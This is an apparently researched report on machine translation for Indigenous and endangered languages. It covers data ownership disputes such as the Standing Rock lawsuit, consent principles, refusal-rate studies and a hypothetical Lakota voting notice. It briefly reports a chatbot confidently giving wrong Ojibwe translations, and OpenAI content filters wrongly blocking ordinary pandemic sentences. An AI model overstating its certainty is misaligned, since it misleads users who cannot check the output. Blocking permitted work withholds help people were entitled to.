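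Withholding the data would have protected only some of it. Nunavut has to publish in Inuktut, and anyone can download the legislature's matched debates, so a company could have trained a translator on public text without asking. The government could have withheld its translation databases, the 13 hours of recordings and the work of checkers such as Palluq-Cloutier. These probably made the translator better than one built from public text alone, and they gave the government something to bargain with.

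Neither the government's press release nor Microsoft's blog post on the 2024 launch includes the terms, such as whether Microsoft may use the data in other products or what happens if it drops the service, so it is difficult to judge how well the government bargained. The blog post says that the government "generously shared" the recordings and that the project paved the way for work on other Indigenous languages, so the company gained experience as well as data. Nunavut's staff could also lose a tool that some use every day, as the US Weather Service did when its contract lapsed.

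Wide access also lets people who cannot read Inuktitut publish text in it, as happened with the machine-translated pages on the Inuktitut Wikipedia. Nunavut can set rules for its own employees, but it cannot stop an agency in Ottawa or a company in Toronto from pasting an English notice into the same free tool and sending out the result.

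## Who controls language data: Standing Rock and the rules communities have written

The Government of Nunavut could offer Microsoft its Inuktitut documents because it owned them. Many communities cannot do this because outsiders own the best recordings and textbooks of their language. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation spans the border of North and South Dakota, has been trying to recover such material since 2022. In May of that year, its Tribal Council voted unanimously to banish the Lakota Language Consortium and its European founders, Wilhelm Meya and Jan Ullrich. The Consortium is the nonprofit that developed the Standard Lakota Orthography.

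### How the consortium came to own the recordings

The consortium began working with Standing Rock elders in the 2000s. According to *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024), the tribe at first saw the work as a way to revive the language. In 2005, Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker born in 1933, and other elders, who helped him compile a dictionary. The consortium later published textbooks, flashcards, children's books and a dictionary app, and registered the copyrights in its own name alone.

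The speakers signed release forms. The consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in the tribe's own court, quotes one from July 2007 that gives the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" recordings in "all current or future formats". The wording is broad enough that the consortium could arguably let an AI company train on the recordings without asking the speakers again. Nobody could have explained that use to an elder signing the form in 2007, 15 years before ChatGPT. There is no evidence that the consortium has allowed it.

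After Delores Taken Alive died in 2020, her grandson Ray, who teaches Lakota, looked for recordings of her. By his account, Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. In January 2021 Ray turned a chapter of the consortium's grammar book, for which his grandmother had been a main source, into a lesson on the language app Memrise, which deleted it after receiving a copyright notice. In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, he calculates from tax filings that the consortium took in about $1.35 million from sales, classes and services between 2014 and 2018, while elders might earn $25 to $50 an hour. The $1.35 million is income before costs, not profit.

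The consortium has repeatedly said that it did not copyright the Lakota language. That is correct, since copyright covers recordings and books but not the words of a language. But *Speaking Authorship*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, points out that this distinction matters less when a language has few fluent speakers and one organization owns much of the teaching material.

The local news report *Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banishes Lakota Language Consortium* says the council accused the consortium of misappropriating Lakota language and culture. According to Schafer's paraphrase of the council's resolution, the tribe wants to reclaim resources made on its land with its elders' help, and future outside language projects must pay contributors fairly.

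Other Sioux tribes have not all taken the same side. In 2023 the consortium filed an ethics complaint against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, which put their teaching licenses at risk. Nine tribes, including Standing Rock, wrote in the couple's support, and the state board ruled for them. The Oglala Sioux Tribe of the Pine Ridge Reservation, which had supported the consortium in the past, did not write. Three schools on the reservation work with the consortium. Standing Rock citizens also disagree. In June 2022 the radio program Native America Calling had both a co-author of the ban and a member of the consortium's board as guests.

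### The lawsuit in tribal court

In October 2024 the council resolved to sue for the recordings and anything made from them. Its complaint has six counts of breach of contract and one under the tribe's Cultural Resource Code of 2015. The code bans the sale of cultural resources on the reservation, and its definition of them may include "intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language".

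The consortium asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. Its lawyers say that every speaker made a private agreement and was paid, and that the tribal government had no part in these agreements. *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, a blog post by mctlaw, one of the law firms in the case, says less definitely that the speakers "were paid, or offered payment". Taken Alive told Schafer he was not sure whether his grandmother had been paid.

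The consortium also says that in October 2022, five months after the ban, it sent the tribe 12 recordings with a free and irrevocable license to use them. The consortium promises on its website that the tribes will own all the data. A license gives the tribe less than ownership, because the consortium presumably keeps the copyright and could license the recordings to someone else.

On the law, the consortium argues that the contract claims are older than the tribe's six-year limit and that the code cannot apply to anything before 2015. Its most important argument is that if the code covers every recording of Lakota speech, a member would need the council's permission to sell a traditional story or dub a film into Lakota. Its lawyers want the court to apply the code only to works the tribe would own even without it.

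The concern about individual members is reasonable, since an elder has a strong claim to decide what happens to her own voice. But as the consortium reads it, the code would add little protection for the language, because a tribe can already defend recordings it owns. The council could perhaps avoid the problem by exempting members' own work and requiring permission only from outside organizations. No ruling on the motion was publicly known in early December 2026.

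### Consent, OCAP and CARE

The main question in the Standing Rock case is whether one speaker can give permission for something that a whole people shares. Indigenous organizations and the United Nations have written rules on this, and most require more than an individual's signature.

Free, prior and informed consent appears in several articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Consent is free if nobody pressures the people, prior if they are asked before the work starts, and informed if they know what the data is for. They give it through their own institutions. Morgan Gray, a policy analyst and member of the Chickasaw Nation, told High Country News that a tribe needs complete information, time to consider it and the right to refuse, even if the outsider's motives are altruistic. A developer who wants to add Lakota to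 a translator would therefore have to ask the tribes before collecting text, and leave the language out if they said no.

Consent is hard to withdraw once a model has been trained. A developer can delete a recording from a collection, but the only reliable way to remove what the model learned from it is to retrain the model without it.

First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession, in 1998 (Feakins, 2026, *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink*). Under OCAP a community owns its information collectively, controls how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is, and physically holds it. Taken Alive's complaint was about access, because he could not get the recordings. An official who pastes a Cree letter into a commercial chatbot creates a possession problem, because the company then has a copy on its own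 servers.

CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote these principles to complement FAIR, an earlier set that encourages researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under CARE, a translation system should benefit the community as a whole, and the community should have authority over its data. People who work with the data are responsible for showing how they use it and for supporting the community's own skills. They must also put the community's rights and wellbeing first, including in later uses of the data. A developer who publishes a clean, well-labeled collection of Lakota text can follow FAIR and still violate CARE.

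### Which rules bind in law

None of these three sets of rules binds a private developer directly. The Declaration is not a treaty. The United States voted against it in 2007 and announced its support in 2011, but has not adopted it in domestic law. Canada passed an act in 2021 that commits the federal government to bring its laws into line with the Declaration, but that duty does not fall on private developers. OCAP and CARE become enforceable only when someone writes them into a contract, license, grant or statute.

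Copyright is legally binding, but it protects the copyright holder, who is often not the speaker. Moorkens and Jannet note that the law treats a translation as an original work, yet translators usually transfer the rights to their clients and have had no say in how their work is reused. Many countries have also created copyright exceptions for training LLMs. A tribe that does not hold the copyright therefore has little legal basis to object, and in some countries even a tribe that does hold it might lose a legal challenge.

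The law professor Trevor Reed told the music blog Shouts that the Native American Languages Act of 1990 gives individuals no rights they could enforce in court, but reaffirms tribes' power to legislate on language. Tribal law is hard to apply to most AI companies, though, because they train their models far from any reservation. *Creative Sovereignties* (2024) proposes that tribal law govern creative works made on tribal land and that federal copyright law enforce the resulting rights everywhere else. Tribes could choose ordinary copyright instead.

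*Speaking Authorship* makes a narrower proposal, that Congress create a legal presumption that a tribe is joint author of any language materials a non-Indigenous person makes about its language. Since a joint author in the United States can use the work without the other's permission, the tribe could have approved Taken Alive's lesson itself. But the proposal would do more for the tribe's access to the materials than for its control over them, because either joint author can also grant nonexclusive licenses alone, as long as they share the proceeds. The consortium could still license its dictionary to an AI company.

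### Ten questions for companies, and a charge against Meta

In June 2026 two organizations that support endangered languages addressed the companies directly. They were the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit. They wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* with Aidan Pine, a researcher at National Research Council Canada. It includes ten questions for communities to put to a technology company:

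| Subject | What the company is to explain |
|---|---|
| Intent and consent | Why it is building the tool, and how it gets consent first |
| Data sources | Where its training data came from, including "public domain" material |
| Consultation | Its policies on finding data and on developing and publishing models |
| Policy | How its rules fit OCAP, CARE and FAIR |
| Engagement | Whether it works with communities long-term or only on short projects |
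| Performance | Whether qualified speakers review a model before its release |
| Risk | Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Harm | How it holds back poor models and responds to objections |
| Benefits | Whether it pays communities adequately and shares the gains |
| Track record | What it has done for Indigenous languages, especially since 2019 |

The question on performance also covers how a company checks that the speakers it works with have the authority to share their community's information, which is the issue at Standing Rock. A public body could ask a translation vendor the same ten questions before signing a contract, and the answer on speaker review would probably be the most useful.

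The document's main accusation is against Meta. Pine and the two organizations say that Meta built text-to-speech models, which read written text aloud, for four Indigenous languages in Canada. They say it scraped the recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, which distributes audio Bibles, in apparent violation of that organization's terms. They also say that Meta released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used, and that its researchers reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers beforehand. The document does not include a reply from Meta, so it does not establish whether the company had an agreement with the publisher or disputes the account.

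If the accusation is right, the publisher would have the clearest legal claim, because it set the terms. The readers may have signed away their rights, as the Lakota elders did, and their communities may never have had any legal rights. Pine and the two organizations also report that communities fear someone could use such tools to imitate members' voices, including those of people who have died. Listeners might then hear an invented translation in a voice they recognize.

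One of the document's examples is weaker because it describes FEMA's Alaska documents as "believed to be AI-translated", although the evidence suggests that someone copied the Yup'ik text from an old collection of interviews. This does not affect the claims about Meta.

Pine and the two organizations advise communities not to rush into partnerships, to publish terms of use, to block scraping and to consider taking some language data offline. They want companies to let their community partners fully own the data and models, and to release nothing openly without clear consent from a community's language authority. Few large companies could accept full community ownership of a single model that covers hundreds of languages, but they could accept it for a separate model of one language.

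### Tools that communities control

The example Indigenous technologists cite most is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. In 2013 it built its own audio and video platform to avoid depending on YouTube or Spotify. It later collected thousands of voice samples from supporters and used them to build a program that transcribes Māori speech. In 2026 it released a dictation app for Māori and New Zealand English.

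Supporters gave their recordings under the Kaitiakitanga License. Feakins says it ensures that the data is used only to benefit Māori. Taken Alive, who wants something like it for Lakota, describes it more loosely as open source with first preference for Māori, who get any new tools and jobs before the wider public. He says the license is based on guardianship rather than ownership. Legally, it still depends on permission and copyright, as the Lakota Language Consortium's release form does, but it leaves the decisions with Māori.

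The license shows that people will contribute recordings to an institution they trust. It is a less useful guide to translating official messages, because transcribing spoken Māori is easier than translating an English notice into correct Māori. Māori also has far more speakers than Lakota.

Heritage Lab, the Nunavik nonprofit with the closed Inuktitut system, started in 2024 in response to the language's decline and to AI-written Inuktitut books on Amazon. Its tools include a dictionary with recordings of real speakers and a scanner that recognizes English, French and Inuktitut. Russell says a language committee checks every word. The system runs on a computer the size of a toaster, and Heritage Lab stores the data at a Mohawk data center in Kahnawake, Quebec.

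It is reliable because its functions are limited. Michael Sherbert, the AI ethics expert, told Russell that a closed system can return the Algonquin word for "beaver", *amik*, if it has the entry, but cannot explain the word or use it in a sentence. It would therefore not invent a voting notice, but it could not write one either. Heritage Lab also has no consistent long-term funding.

On the Pine Ridge Reservation, the group Thunder Valley has written its own principles for collecting Lakota data and is working with a tribal college to store it (Public News Service, 2023). Its language director, Dallas Nelson, said that young people "should never have to buy their language". Standing Rock now has its own online hub for writings from as early as the 1870s, radio broadcasts and videos that institutions around the country have returned (DELAMAN, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Language and Culture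 Institute*). The community decides who can see what. Indiana University's Institute for Indigenous Knowledge is planning a similar return of Lakota, Dakota and other collections, though it is still forming its team.

Some researchers publish their methods but keep the texts private, as the team that transcribed Ella Deloria's Lakota manuscripts did. Others can then reuse the methods on another language, but they cannot check the results against the original pages.

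### Does withholding text make translation worse?

The strongest argument for openness is that withholding text can harm a language's own speakers. Translation systems learn from text, so every collection a community withholds leaves public models a little weaker, and officials will use those models anyway. If a model's Lakota is bad partly because the good Lakota text is in a private archive, Lakota speakers will receive the bad notices.

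Being left out of technology is also a harm in itself. Sara Child, an educator from the Kwakiutl Nation in British Columbia, told Feakins that the nature app iNaturalist asked her in 2023 for a list of plant names in Kwak'wala. After she compiled it, the organization told her that it could not upload the data. She described this as being "left behind in this next colonial wave". According to Taken Alive's account of his talk, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media thinks that communities who want their language to be everywhere might do well to work with large technology companies, as long as the communities receive royalties.

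For the smallest languages, though, opening the archives would probably do little to improve machine translation. In Meta's tests, translation out of English fell well short of usable even for languages with far more parallel text than Lakota. Deloria's few transcribed pages would not close that gap for a general model. A somewhat better model could even be riskier if its mistakes were still frequent but harder to notice.

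A small collection is more useful in a system built for one language. The Nheengatu model, for example, did fairly well on dictionary-style sentences, though not on legal text. A community could train such a model itself and keep both the data and the model.

Community control can also produce more language data, because speakers may agree to be recorded only if their community keeps the material. The First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun in the Yukon has six fluent speakers of its dialect of Northern Tutchone. When it began recording elders, they were wary and asked who would own the recordings. Russell reports that they became keen to speak on camera once they understood that the First Nation would keep them.

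This reply is weaker for a language with a large body of text. Withholding Nunavut's government translations would have hurt the public translator much more than withholding Deloria's pages hurts ChatGPT. The reply could also weaken for small languages if future models learn to translate well from a grammar book and a dictionary. Each private text would then matter more, which would improve the community's bargaining position.

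It is not always clear who would make the decision. Kwak'wala speakers belong to 18 nations, and some of their stories pass down through particular families. A council might be able to approve the use of ordinary vocabulary but not of a family's story. In 2023, Columbia University funded the scanning of about 8,500 pages of Kwak'wala manuscripts from the early twentieth century, an unusually large collection from which a language model could learn a good deal. Some communities approach developers themselves. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer scientist whose project works on Kwak'wala and three other languages, told Feakins that "we don't recruit".

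Communities therefore reach different answers, so Nunavut's agreement with Microsoft is no evidence that Standing Rock would want a similar one.

### What one official's request does

An official who pastes an English notice into a chatbot for translation into Lakota takes no new data from the community, because the notice contains no Lakota and the model was trained earlier. If developers violated anyone's rights, they did so when they collected the training data. The request adds slightly to demand for the product, and any fee goes to the company rather than to the speakers whose sentences were used in training.

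Translating in the other direction, however, gives a company new Lakota text. When an official pastes an elder's Lakota letter to the agency into the same chatbot, the company may also receive the elder's medical or family details. Depending on the service's terms, it may keep the text and train on it. The same applies when a speaker corrects a machine draft and the official pastes the correction back in. Such corrections are among the most valuable data a company could get for a small language.

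Once a machine-translated notice is on a government website, other developers can collect it as an example of real Lakota. The notice may also put a public body's name on a spelling or term that the tribe has rejected. The tribe's laws on its language would not bind a state election office, but an office that never asks the tribe is in practice choosing the spelling for it.

Under the UN Declaration, states are to consult Indigenous peoples before adopting administrative measures that may affect them. A single notice hardly counts as such a measure, but a decision to translate every notice by machine plausibly does. States are also to ensure that Indigenous people can understand and be understood in political, legal and administrative proceedings, with interpretation where necessary. An agency that sent everything in English to respect a tribe's control of its data would fall short of this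 second duty.

Hiring a human translator avoids the invented words but doesn't settle who owns the translation. Translators usually hand their rights to the client, so an agency could end up owning the Lakota text. A vendor whose software stores each sentence, as Prisma's in Alaska might, could also reuse it. The agency needs only the right to publish its notice, so the contract could leave all other rights with the translator or the tribe and bar the vendor from training on the text.

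## How often models refuse: a test on four Uralic languages

An official who asks a chatbot for a notice in an endangered language may get a refusal. Refusal is a form of abstention, in which a model gives no translation, or only part of one, because it is likely to be wrong. *Evaluating OpenAI GPT Models for Translation of Endangered Uralic Languages* (Tereshchenko, Hämäläinen and Myroniuk, 2025) measured how often five OpenAI models refused to translate Finnish into Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, four endangered languages of Russia in the same family as Finnish.

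### What the study counted

The researchers chose five sentences for each language, from a book about Finland and a Soviet children's book. They gave each model a plain instruction to translate, without mentioning that it could decline. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are "reasoning" models that work through intermediate steps before answering. All five date from 2025 or earlier.

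The models attempted a translation in 58.8% of responses and refused outright in 21.2%. The other 20% were very short replies that showed the model could not do the task. Refusal rates varied widely by language.

| Language | Responses | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moksha | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |
| Udmurt | 19 | 8 | 42.1% |
| Komi-Zyrian | 22 | 8 | 36.4% |
| Erzya | 22 | 6 | 27.3% |

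Tereshchenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning models refuse less often, by 16 percentage points, and therefore suit these languages better.

### Why the figures are unreliable

With 19 to 22 responses per language, a single refusal changes the rate by about five percentage points. A standard 95% interval runs from about 43% to 80% for Moksha and from 13% to 48% for Erzya, so the real difference between the two could be small. These intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent responses when they are replies to the same five sentences.

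Testing five models on 20 sentences should have produced 100 responses, but the table has only 85. The missing ones may have been blank. In one of the study's examples, o4-mini returned nothing for an Udmurt sentence, yet its refusal rate for Udmurt is 0%. If the researchers left out blank replies, o4-mini's overall refusal rate of 8.3%, the lowest of the five, understates how often it failed to give a translation.

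The tables are also inconsistent. GPT-4 refused 20% of the time for Komi-Zyrian and Udmurt and never for the other two languages, an average of 10%, but its overall rate is listed as 45%. For o3, the rates by language average 35%, but the overall rate is listed as 50%. The 16-point advantage is based on the overall rates. Averaging the rates by language reduces it to about 13 points, and by those averages GPT-4, which does not reason before answering, refuses much less often than o3.

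Tereshchenko and colleagues attribute the high refusal rate for Moksha largely to its complex word structure. This is doubtful because Erzya, which had the lowest rate, is Moksha's closest relative and builds words in much the same way. GPT-4 never refused a Moksha sentence, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused four out of five.

### Why a refusal rate needs an accuracy rate

The study ranks the models' "performance" by how rarely they refused, with o4-mini as "Best". Even by that standard the ranking is inconsistent, since it rates o3 "Good" and GPT-4o-mini "Poor" although both have a refusal rate of 50%. More seriously, the researchers did not score the translations, so a model that invented a translation for every sentence would rank first.

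A later test on the same four languages suggests how bad the attempts may have been. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, tested 31 models that anyone can download. A linguist judged the English translations produced by the strongest, Qwen3.8-27B. Without help, the model conveyed the content of only 13 of 272 sentences. It translated an Erzya sentence about someone firing a shotgun and smashing a merchant's head as "The cold wind and the rain poured down in sheets."

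None of the model's 68 unaided translations from Erzya was acceptable, although the OpenAI models had refused Erzya least often. When the model could use dictionary and grammar tools, the number of acceptable translations across all four languages rose from 13 to 55, but about four in five translations were still unacceptable.

Results were worse for translation into the four languages, which is the direction used for official messages. Without help, ten models averaged between 3.4 and 5.4 on chrF++. Unrelated sentences in the same language score between 9.3 and 10.8 against the human translations, so they resembled those translations more than the models' output did.

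The OpenAI models may have been more accurate than these smaller ones. But if their accuracy was roughly similar, most of the 58.8% of responses that the study counts as successes were wrong, and refusing would have been better than giving those wrong answers.

Other research shows that the models most willing to translate do not always translate best. *A Komi-Yazva–Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) tested translation into Russian from Komi-Yazva, a small relative of Komi-Zyrian. The model with the best translations completed fewer sentences than several weaker models.

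Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with pandemic messages. GPT-5.4-mini attempted all 36 languages in both directions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to produce translations to or from Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. No system, including GPT-5.4-mini, produced usable output in either direction for those three languages. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked certain pandemic sentences, so some translations were missing for reasons unrelated to language.

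Newer models seldom refuse, even when they are allowed to. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models several tasks in 203 languages and told them they could decline. The models typically answered more than 94% of requests, and much of what they produced was wrong. GPT-5.4 produced the best translations but averaged only 35 on chrF++ when translating out of English.

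Asking a model which languages it supports is no safer. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model in 20 different wordings, and Llama 4 Maverick listed from one language to 183, depending on the wording.

### Selective answering: a ten-sentence example

A useful refusal policy has the model answer the requests it is likely to get right and decline the rest. Researchers measure this with two numbers, for which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the formulas:

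coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

N is the number of requests, C the number of correct answers and E the number of wrong ones. Coverage is the share of requests that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that declines every request has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to judge.

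Suppose two models each translate a ten-sentence voting notice and give a confidence score for every sentence. A speaker finds that each model got five sentences right. The table shows what happens if a model gives only the translation it is most confident in, then its top two, and so on.

| Sentences answered | Coverage | Model A: wrong | Model A: risk | Model B: wrong | Model B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
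| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 60% | 2 | 33% | 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 2 | 29% | 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 80% | 3 | 38% | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 4 | 44% | 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 50% | 5 | 50% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Model A's curve mostly rises, because its wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Model B's curve ends up close to 50% risk, because its confidence is only weakly related to whether its answers are right. At a refusal rate of 50%, Model A gives one wrong sentence and Model B gives three.

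Even Model A would not produce a usable notice. To avoid all errors in a ten-sentence notice, it would have to stop after two sentences, and the closing time might be in one of the other eight.

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not make selective answering work. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

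### Whether confidence predicts errors

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models' confidence is a weak guide in low-resource languages. None of the confidence studies described here tested translation into an endangered language, so their results are only indirect evidence about translating a notice into Lakota or Yup'ik.

The most detailed of them covers 16 African languages, including Swahili and Amharic, and uses multiple-choice questions. Grimbly calculated how many of the African-language questions each model could answer, most confident first, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average across seven models was 7.6%. If their confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, they could have answered 50.8%. Low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%.

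Grimbly then adjusted the confidence scores to match the models' real accuracy. This removed most of the calibration error but left coverage almost unchanged, because the answers stayed in the same order. In the ten-sentence example, lowering all of Model B's scores would not move its correct sentences to the top.

Confidence can also be estimated by asking a model the same question several times and taking the share of answers that match, but this did no better. For the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 repeats, no level of agreement kept the error rate within the English limit, so coverage was zero. Repeating a question can reveal a guess that changes each time, but not an error the model makes consistently.

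*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a study of factual questions in five languages, including Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in the lower-resource languages, but methods for detecting wrong answers often lost much less accuracy. Methods that use a model's internal signals worked better than those that compare repeated answers. An official using an ordinary chatbot can't see those signals, but a company could build such a check into its product.

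The company would also have to set the cutoff separately for each language, because one that looks safe in English could let through many more errors in other languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a model answered only the half of the requests it was most confident about. On one test, 8% of its answers in English were wrong, compared with 29% in Urdu.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether two older models, Aya 23 and Llama 3, could find errors in their own translations. The models translated English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. The researchers then asked the models for their confidence in five ways, such as a number for each word or a list of doubtful passages, and compared the answers with errors that people had marked.

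The study used the F1 score, which is 1 if a method flags every error and nothing else. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.23, while random guessing averaged about 0.05. The models' internal probabilities did about as well as their stated confidence, but the two hardly correlated.

Internal probabilities are a poor guide in translation partly because many sentences have several correct versions. If a model splits its probability between "start" and "begin", each looks uncertain although both are right. Marashian and colleagues note that errors in large languages are hard to find because they are rare, and that low-resource languages still need testing with human judges. Errors would be more common there, but the models would have less knowledge to recognize them. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average and more so on hard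 tasks, which is another reason to doubt their probabilities.

For example, *Ojibwe Chat* reports that workshop participants asked a chatbot to translate "I know him" from English into Ojibwe and got *Niminwendaan*. Someone who could judge the answer told the chatbot it was wrong. It apologized and, with no sign of doubt, offered *Nindinaan* or *Nindinawem* as "the correct translation", which was wrong too.

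This is one exchange with a tool of unknown origin, so it proves little about current models. The chatbot said a team at OpenAI had made it, but a model's account of its own origin is weak evidence. Still, a learner or an official who couldn't consult a speaker of the language would have stopped at the first answer.

### Rejection and deferral in translation systems

Some translation research uses "rejection" to mean penalizing the worse of two translations during training, rather than refusing a request. *X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator for 50 mostly well-resourced languages, trained with a method called adaptive rejection. The system is given two translations of a sentence and learns to favor the better one. The two often differ by only a few words, so a strong penalty on the worse one also discourages good wording that both share. The method therefore reduces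 the penalty when the system assigns the two similar probabilities. Nothing in this method teaches the system to decline a request.

Deferral is closer to real abstention. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a small model translate every sentence and used quality estimation to decide which ones to pass to a larger model. Passing on 30% to 50% of the sentences was enough to match the larger model's quality. A public body could use the same design but send the doubtful sentences to a human translator.

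The design depends on a program that can spot bad translations, which is hard to do in the languages that most need it. *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reports that LLMs have trouble judging translations in low-resource languages with complex word forms. Meta's BLASER 3 is also much weaker at judging translations out of English than into English. The rule-based Paiute translator avoids this problem by marking the words it lacks, but it can express only what its grammar rules cover.

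## Translate, warn or decline: a request for a voting notice in Lakota

Whether it is right to refuse a particular translation request depends on who will read the text, whether anyone can correct it first, and what happens to the readers if they get nothing. A refusal rate leaves out these details, so this section works through an imagined request.

In this imagined case, the auditor who runs elections in a South Dakota county has moved a polling place three weeks before the June primary. Many older voters in the precinct speak Lakota. The auditor, who does not, gives a chatbot the English notice and asks for a Lakota version to mail out and tape to the door of the old polling place:

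"Your polling place has moved from the school to the fire station at 210 Main Street. The polls are open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on Tuesday, June 6. If you have questions, call 605-555-0142."

### What Section 203 requires

Under Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act, a state or county that the rule covers may not provide voting materials only in English. Voting materials include registration and voting notices, according to the U.S. Code's *Bilingual election requirements*, so the auditor's notice would count. The rule runs until August 2032. A county falls under it if, among its voting-age citizens, any one of these is true:

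- more than 10,000 belong to one language minority and have limited English;
- more than 5% belong to one language minority and have limited English;
- the county contains part of a reservation where more than 5% of the Native citizens of voting age share a language and have limited English.

The group's illiteracy rate must also be higher than the national rate. Illiteracy here means not having completed fifth grade.

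Under a separate provision, a county only has to give information orally in languages that are "historically unwritten." The Justice Department's *Language Minority Citizens* puts most Native American languages in this group. The oral information must still cover everything the county tells its English-speaking voters, as the Justice Department argued in the Alaska case *Toyukak v. Treadwell*.

People have written Lakota for more than a century, but earlier arrangements for Lakota voters relied on speech. In a 2010 agreement with the Justice Department, Shannon County, home to the Pine Ridge Reservation, promised trained bilingual officials and a Lakota audio ballot at every polling place. So a covered county could probably announce a new polling place on the radio and through bilingual staff, without written Lakota.

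### Whether the law covers Lakota speakers now

Section 203 does not currently cover any Lakota-speaking area. The Census Bureau decides which places are covered, and its latest list, in the Federal Register's *Voting Rights Act Amendments of 2006, Determinations Under Section 203* (2021), includes no county in South Dakota, North Dakota or Montana for any language. It includes three counties in Nebraska, all for Spanish.

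The Census Bureau makes a new list every five years, according to its *Section 203 Language Determinations*, so the next is due in December 2026. It had not appeared by early that month. A new list takes effect on publication, and no court can review it, so the auditor should check again before the primary.

Section 203 coverage has changed before. According to the 2010 agreement with the Justice Department, it applied to Shannon County from 1975 to 1992 and again from 2002. The next list, in 2011, dropped South Dakota entirely, after 18 of its counties had been covered. *South Dakota ballots no longer offered in Lakota*, an excerpt from a 2011 column by Bob Mercer, reports that, as a result, the state went back to English-only recordings on its voting machines for 2012. Since 2006, machines in 11 counties had played recordings of speakers reading the ballot in Lakota.

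A language can lose its coverage as it dies out, because the test counts people with limited English and most remaining speakers of Lakota also speak English. Turtle Talk's *New Census Figures Allow South Dakota to Avoid Offering Language Support Services* reports that fewer than 6,000 of the 120,000 members of Sioux tribes spoke Lakota or Dakota at the time, and that the average speaker was 60. Even if all of these speakers had limited English, they would have made up less than 5% of the members, though the share would be higher among adults and on some reservations. Kevin Killer, a state legislator from Pine Ridge, objected that fluent speakers do vote and prefer to have an interpreter at the polls.

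Section 4(f)(4) of the Act also covered Shannon County, but it relied on a formula that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013, so it probably no longer binds any county. The eCFR's *Jurisdictions Covered Under Sections 4(f)(4) and 203(c)*, an appendix to the federal regulations, could easily mislead an official searching online, because it still lists areas under both sections from older determinations. Shannon County is now Oglala Lakota County, as Buffalo's Fire's *Supreme Court ruling robs Native Americans of 'silent partner' in legislative redistricting* notes.

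Two other laws may still apply. A 1976 state law, in the South Dakota Codified Laws' *Linguistic assistance to Indians provided by counties* (2026), requires auditors in affected counties to provide a person in every precinct who is proficient in English and the local Sioux dialect. The section does not name the counties, so the auditor would have to check whether theirs is included. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act applies nationwide and lets voters who cannot read or write bring a helper of their choice, with a few exceptions such as their employer, according to the Fair Elections Center's *Election Officials' Guide to language Access*. That right is now harder to enforce in both Dakotas because the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that ended private lawsuits, an important way of enforcing it there, according to Hansi Lo Wang's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026).

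Unless the state law or the new list requires a Lakota notice, the auditor is trying to help voters without being obliged to. If getting one proves difficult, the auditor can legally send the English notice alone.

### Four responses to the auditor

In the first response, the chatbot returns a few lines that look like Lakota and adds no comment. The auditor prints them.

In the second, it returns the same lines with a warning that they may contain serious errors and that a Lakota speaker should check them.

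The third response is a partial answer. The chatbot uses only Lakota sentences that people have already verified, such as one meaning "The place where you vote has changed", and leaves the rest in English:

Fire station, 210 Main Street
Tuesday, June 6, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.
605-555-0142

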